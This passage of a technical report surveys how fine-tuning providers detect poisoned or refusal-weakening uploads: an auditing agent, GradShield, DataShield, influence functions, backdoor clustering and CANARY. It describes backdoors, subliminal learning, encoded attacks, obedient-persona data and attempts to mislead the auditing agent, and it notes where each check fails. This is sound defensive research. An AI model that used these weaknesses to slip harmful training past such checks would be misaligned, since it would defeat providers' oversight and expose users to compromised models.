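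In the diluted upload, an agent that looks at 20 random examples out of 1,000 has only an 18 percent chance of seeing any of the ten adversarial ones. Egler and colleagues found that the agent mostly missed this attack unless it used the summary tool.

The 56.2 percent detection rate depends heavily on allowing one false alarm. Each set of tools had 100 benign audits, so a 1 percent false-positive rate means one false alarm, and raising the threshold enough to remove it would have cut detection to 6.2 percent. Without Python, the agent detected only 4.2 percent at the same false-positive rate, but the two sets of tools performed almost equally at a 5 percent false-positive rate. A few benign audits with high scores probably explain most of the gap at 1 percent. A provider that wanted no false alarms would have done better with the adapted benchmark and no summaries, where the detection rate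 was 45.3 percent.

The 100 benign audits also came from only five jobs, so they are weak evidence of how often the agent would wrongly accuse a new customer. Similarly, 56.2 percent is an average over repeated audits of eight attacks. With all the tools, the agent caught each attack at least once. It caught subliminal learning least often, and sometimes for a reason only loosely related to the attack. The backdoored job got some of the highest scores, which Egler and colleagues attribute to descriptions of such attacks in Claude's training data.

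Some false alarms had a basis. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, but its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The agent gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. More tools for probing a model also made it easier to find small losses of safety after benign training. A strong enough auditor can get harmful answers even from a benign model.

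Egler and colleagues had a second agent read the reports of ten separate audits and investigate further. When auditing was limited to examining the dataset and querying the models, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6 to 49.4 percent.

A single audit with those two tools took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about \$1, while the average fine-tuning job cost \$120. Ten audits and a review would cost more than \$10. The tools that run benchmarks and write summaries add to the cost, but the study doesn't give a figure.

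Other models did worse as auditors. OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 20.3 percent for Claude using the same two tools, and Qwen 2.5 72B was too insensitive to detect most attacks. All three models are now old, and a newer one might detect more attacks or wrongly flag more benign jobs. An attacker can also write training examples meant to mislead the auditor. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed.

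### Gradients: the direction of a training step

A provider can estimate what an example will do to a model without training on it. The gradient of a quantity shows how much it would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. *GradShield* compares the gradient of the training loss with the gradient of a measure of safety:

1. Take a harmful request and compute $S$, the model's raw value for a first word typical of refusing minus its raw value for one typical of agreeing.
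2. Compute the gradient of $S$ with respect to the weights. One request is enough in practice.
3. For each example $i$ in the upload, compute the gradient of the training loss $\ell_i$.
4. Multiply the two gradients, weight by weight, and add up the products.

$$F_i = \nabla_w \ell_i \cdot \nabla_w S$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so a positive $F_i$ means that a step on example $i$ makes the model less likely to refuse. Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ and an example's loss gradient is $(2, -1)$. The score is 2, and a training step of size 0.01 lowers $S$ by 0.02. An example with loss gradient $(0, 3)$ scores zero, however much it improves the model's performance on its task. The actual score also applies the optimiser's update rule to the loss gradient.

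This score can flag examples that weaken refusals but contain no harmful text. In one test, the upload combined 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 examples that train the model to take on an obedient persona. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 75 percent of the time with no filter, 53 percent after filtering with Llama Guard, 29 percent with OpenAI's moderation tool and 1 percent with GradShield. These are averages over five runs, and the Llama Guard result varied widely between runs. When openly harmful answers replaced the 100 persona examples, the rates were 98 percent with no filter, 7 percent with Llama Guard, 75 percent with OpenAI's tool and 1 percent with GradShield, so gradients add little to a good guard model when the text is plainly harmful.

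GradShield must also choose a cutoff for each upload. It fits one or two bell curves to the scores, whichever describes them better, and removes the examples on the harmful side of the cutoff. After retraining, it tests the model's safety and its performance on the customer's task. If either is too low, it moves the cutoff and tries again, and it rejects the job if it runs out of attempts. The next table shows attack success on files of 1,000 examples with different proportions of harmful examples.

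| Harmful share of the upload (%) | Attack success, no filter (%) | After one cutoff (%) | After two cutoffs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 1 | not needed |
| 30 | 98 | 2 | not needed |
| 50 | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70 | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90 | 97 | 95 | 25 |

When most of the file is harmful, the scores of harmful examples form the main group, which is probably why the first cutoff removes too few of those examples. This matters little in practice, because a text classifier would flag so much of an openly harmful file that the provider could reject it outright.

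The provider trains on the full upload first and computes scores only if the resulting model fails a safety test, so most honest customers' jobs need no extra work. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training, or 25 percent of a typical four-pass job. Retraining on the filtered data adds about four more passes, so a contaminated job could take about nine passes instead of four.

The method needs the model's weights and gradients, which a provider has for its own models but an outside auditor usually doesn't. It also needs a reliable safety test, because the provider computes the scores only if the model fails that test. A model with a backdoor can pass, and *GradShield* explicitly excludes backdoors and encoded attacks.

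### Activation shifts: how compliant a response is

*DataShield* looks for a similar effect with less computation. It starts from the finding that models fine-tuned on benign data still separate harmful from harmless requests internally but become more compliant overall. This fits with Zhao and colleagues' result that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

The method first needs a direction in the model's activations that represents compliance. The researchers took 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and averaged the activations over the words of each response. Subtracting the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers gives the direction $v$. They used the layer at which the two kinds of response separated most cleanly. An example with prompt $x_i$ and response $y_i$ then gets the score

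$$C_i = \big(\bar h(y_i) - h(x_i)\big)\cdot v$$

where $\bar h(y_i)$ is the average activation over the response. The term $h(x_i)$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and stands in for the answer the original model would have given. A high score means that the training response is more compliant than the model's own answer would be, even if a text classifier finds nothing wrong with it.

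To test the ranking, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on sets of 1,000 examples from ordinary instruction data. The figures are the percentage of direct harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 set that the trained model answered harmfully.

| Method that ranked the examples | Alpaca, 1,000 riskiest | Alpaca, 1,000 safest | Dolly, 1,000 riskiest | Dolly, 1,000 safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 63.75 | 1.50 | 91.00 | 2.00 |
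| Llama Guard 3 | 43.75 | 18.75 | 82.50 | 66.75 |
| None (random examples) | 36.75 | 36.75 | 37.00 | 37.00 |

Llama Guard was fairly good at finding the riskiest Dolly examples but poor at finding safe ones. Training on the 1,000 examples it rated least dangerous did more damage than training on a random 1,000. A low score from a guard model therefore doesn't mean that an example is safe to train on.

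Removing the riskiest fifth of a larger file is less effective. For Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on Alpaca, it cut the share of DirectHarm4 prompts answered harmfully from 61.75 to 32.5 percent, compared with 11 percent before any fine-tuning. For Llama 3 on Dolly, the rate fell only from 79 to 60 percent. Much of the increase in harmful answers must come from examples the filter leaves in, perhaps because training on nearly any ordinary answer makes the model slightly more compliant.

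A false positive is hard to define here, since none of the data is meant to do harm. But a company training a general assistant would lose more of its file than one training a model to sort invoices, because the riskiest examples tend to be long answers to open-ended questions, while classification and information extraction rank as safe.

DataShield took half an hour to score 10,000 examples on one graphics processor. Layer-Aware Representation Filtering, the other activation method, took about ten minutes, and two gradient methods took 3.5 and 6.5 hours. DataShield needs access to the model's activations, but it can run before training.

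### Influence functions: tracing behaviour back to examples

An influence function estimates how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. For the loss $L_{\text{test}}$ on some test items, the influence of example $i$ is

$$I_i = -\,\nabla_w L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell_i$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss and accounts for how the weights affect one another. Without it, the formula is close to GradShield's score. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight. Nobody can invert it exactly for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

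*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) uses influence functions to find training examples that tie a trigger to a wrong answer. Li computed each example's influence on a set of test sentences, then reversed the meaning of the test sentences and computed it again. An ordinary example about sentiment should then have the opposite influence. A poisoned example should have much the same influence as before, because it links its answer to the trigger whatever the rest of the sentence means. A text classifier would have no basis for flagging the poisoned example, because the sentence and its label both look ordinary.

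With one such reversal, the method flagged 653 examples, 23 of them poisoned, for a precision of 3.5 percent. Li then used six transformations on 1,000 examples, 33 of them poisoned. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most caught all 33, with 17 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent. This rule is hard to reconcile with the original idea that a poisoned example can be detected because its influence stays the same. Requiring agreement between kinds of transformation gave 91 percent recall and no false alarms. Those figures imply an accuracy of 99.7 percent, but the reported accuracy is 95.0 percent.

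The computation took up to four hours for 1,000 examples on an A100 processor with T5-small, which has fewer than 100 million parameters. The full method needed too much memory to run on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. A simple cutoff caught every poisoned example in a file that was 5 percent poisoned, but its precision was only 5.9 percent. It must therefore have flagged about 85 percent of the file, which is hardly better than flagging everything.

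*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) notes that methods of this kind require a lot of computation and that comparing gradients directly scales better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent findings that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually removing or reweighting the data.

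Tracing works better when the provider already has a harmful response to explain. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) used gradients of a model's internal representations to rank training examples by how much they contributed to a given response. In a file of 4,750 clean examples and 250 harmful ones, its precision was close to 100 percent. This could help a provider find the cause after a model fails a safety test, but it can't provide the first warning, because someone first has to get the model to produce a harmful response.

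### Clustering responses across an upload

A classifier that scores one example at a time cannot detect that many responses contain the same odd sentence. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage method that uses such repetition to find backdoors and needs no access to the model the customer wants to train.

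First, a small reference model answers every prompt in the file. Software then splits each training response into sentences and measures how many of each sentence's word sequences also appear in the reference answer. The sentence with the least overlap sets the response's score, so a short malicious addition stands out even in a long response. Examples with low scores go on to the second stage.

The software converts each suspicious response into weighted word counts and groups the responses into up to ten clusters. Responses that share a malicious sentence lie close together, while ordinary ones are scattered. The software therefore treats the loosest cluster as clean and keeps only that one.

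On two translation datasets with 1 to 5 percent of the examples poisoned, it caught 96.2 to 99.8 percent of the poisoned examples, with a false-positive rate that rounds to zero. The backdoor worked 80 to 92 percent of the time without the defence and never with it. On smaller samples of the same data, a method that clusters gradients caught 34 to 100 percent of the poisoned examples, with 2.3 to 4.3 percent false positives.

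This approach suits translation because a sentence has few good translations, so any honest response will overlap with the reference. But two good responses to a request for a poem may share almost nothing. Harmful answers on many different subjects may also form no tight cluster, because they don't repeat one sentence. A business that ends every reply with the same sign-off, however, produces the pattern the method is designed to detect. If the method finds more than one cluster among the suspicious responses, it discards something, even when the file is clean. Having a person look at each tight cluster would be safer than deleting it automatically.

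### Comparing hidden states after training

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares the fine-tuned model with the original without asking either to write anything. The method runs 10 to 30 prompts from the customer's field through both models and records the activations at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the network. It subtracts one from the other and passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. It then drops the features that reflect writing style. The score for $m$ prompts is

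$$\bar S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\lVert f(h'_j - h_j)\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_j$ and $h'_j$ are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models and $f$ stands for the filtering. A model that scores much higher than one fine-tuned on clean data is suspect. The method doesn't use the training file, so it can respond to a change in the model when no example looked harmful.

The main experiments trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on benign medical data mixed with harmful medical advice. CANARY separated contaminated from clean models almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 even when only 1 percent of the examples were harmful. A comparison method that searches the model's output for harm detected nothing when the harmful share was below 7.5 percent. Training on a benign persona change or on random tokens left CANARY's AUC at about 0.5, so its score didn't simply measure how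 much the model had changed.

A provider should expect weaker results. For SmolLM2, one of the three other models, the AUC was about 0.82. With low-rank adaptation, which Microsoft uses for its customers' jobs, it was between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that low-rank training also limits how much harm an attacker can implant. GradShield's experiments suggest otherwise. Its unfiltered models also used low-rank training, at a slightly higher rank, and attacks on them succeeded up to 99 percent of the time.

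The false-positive rate of under 2.5 percent also comes from Parekh's threshold, two standard deviations above the clean average, and not from a test on many customers' jobs. All the models had 2 billion parameters or fewer, and the harmful data covered one subject. Once the autoencoder exists, the check takes very little compute per job because each prompt needs only one pass through each model. It requires access to both models' hidden states and a clean fine-tuned model for comparison.

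### Cost, timing and errors compared

| Method | When it runs | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Before training | The upload | A few percent of the training job, for a large guard model |
| Clustering (Chen and colleagues) | Before training | The upload and a small reference model | One answer per prompt from the small model |
| *DataShield* | Before training | Activations, 100 pairs of answers | Half an hour per 10,000 examples |
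| *GradShield* | After a failed safety test | Gradients, a reliable safety test | One training pass, plus retraining |
| Influence functions (Li) | After training | Gradients, test items | Up to four hours per 1,000 examples on a tiny model |
| *CANARY* | After training | Hidden states of both models, a clean reference | Two model passes per prompt, plus initial setup |
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | After training | The upload, conversations with both models | About \$1 with two tools |

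A check before training lets the provider stop a job before paying for it. Checks afterwards can measure what the training did, but by then the provider has already paid for the job.

The false-positive rates aren't directly comparable because the agent's is per audit, while those for clustering and influence functions are per example. *GradShield* and *DataShield* instead report the safety of the final model, and *GradShield* also reports performance on the customer's task. The causes of false alarms also differ. A text classifier raises them over alarming subjects, such as Ayala's violent text, whereas methods that examine the model can raise them because honest fine-tuning changes it too.

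*Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities and responses with those of the original over a fixed list of tasks, to find tasks on which training has introduced biased content. Benign changes were hard to tell from poisoning, and the method could flag words that a model had learned from honest training data. A provider has an advantage here because it can check whether the customer's file explains the new words.

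Most of the methods that look beyond the text have an advantage on unseen attacks because they don't learn from a collection of past attacks. They rely instead on assumptions about what an attack does. GradShield relies on harm showing up in the first word of a reply to a harmful request, clustering relies on repeated output, and the agent has to understand the attack from the data. An attack that doesn't fit the assumption gets through, even if it is already known. The agent's instructions mentioned no particular attack, so the eight jobs were a fair test in that respect, although Claude may have read about some of the attacks. Li held out one category of transformations at a time, rather than one category of attacks.

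### An order for the checks

It makes sense for a provider to start with the cheapest checks and the ones that can prevent wasted training. One possible order is:

1. Run a text classifier on every example when the file arrives, with segment-level scoring for long ones. Reject openly harmful files, and send borderline ones to a reviewer.
2. Look for repetition across the upload. Ask the customer about a tight cluster that the job's purpose doesn't explain.
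3. Score the remaining examples by their activation shift. A file with unusually many high scores can still go ahead, perhaps with added safety examples, but should get a closer audit later.
4. Train the model, then run the ordinary safety test and the comparison of hidden states.
5. If the safety test fails, use gradient scores to find the responsible examples and retrain without them. If the file looks deliberately harmful, reject the job, since a repaired model would still go to an attacker.
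6. Have an agent audit the job before release, using the results of the earlier steps. Repeat the audit ten times only when the first one raises concern or the earlier checks disagree.
7. Monitor the model in use, for example with a probe like CIFR's, for attacks that all the earlier checks missed.

This list omits influence functions because they are too slow and unproven on large models. Tracing a known harmful response back to the training examples behind it could replace the gradient scores in step 5.

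With two tools, the agent's audit is cheap enough to run on every job, at less than 1 percent of the average training cost. But its verdict shouldn't be the only basis for accepting or rejecting a job. If one job in 1,000 is an attack and the agent performs at its best measured rates, it would raise about ten false alarms per 1,000 jobs and catch the attacker slightly more than half the time, so only about one alarm in twenty would be right. A person would have to review the evidence behind each alarm, which is easier with an agent's written report than with a score alone.

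False alarms also add up across the sequence. If five checks each wrongly stop 1 percent of honest jobs, and their errors are independent, together they stop almost 5 percent. Recall improves only to the extent that the checks miss different attacks. The gradient and agent studies suggest that they do, since the agent caught some of the backdoored and encoded jobs that *GradShield* excludes. But the studies used different models and attacks, so the recall of the whole sequence is unknown.
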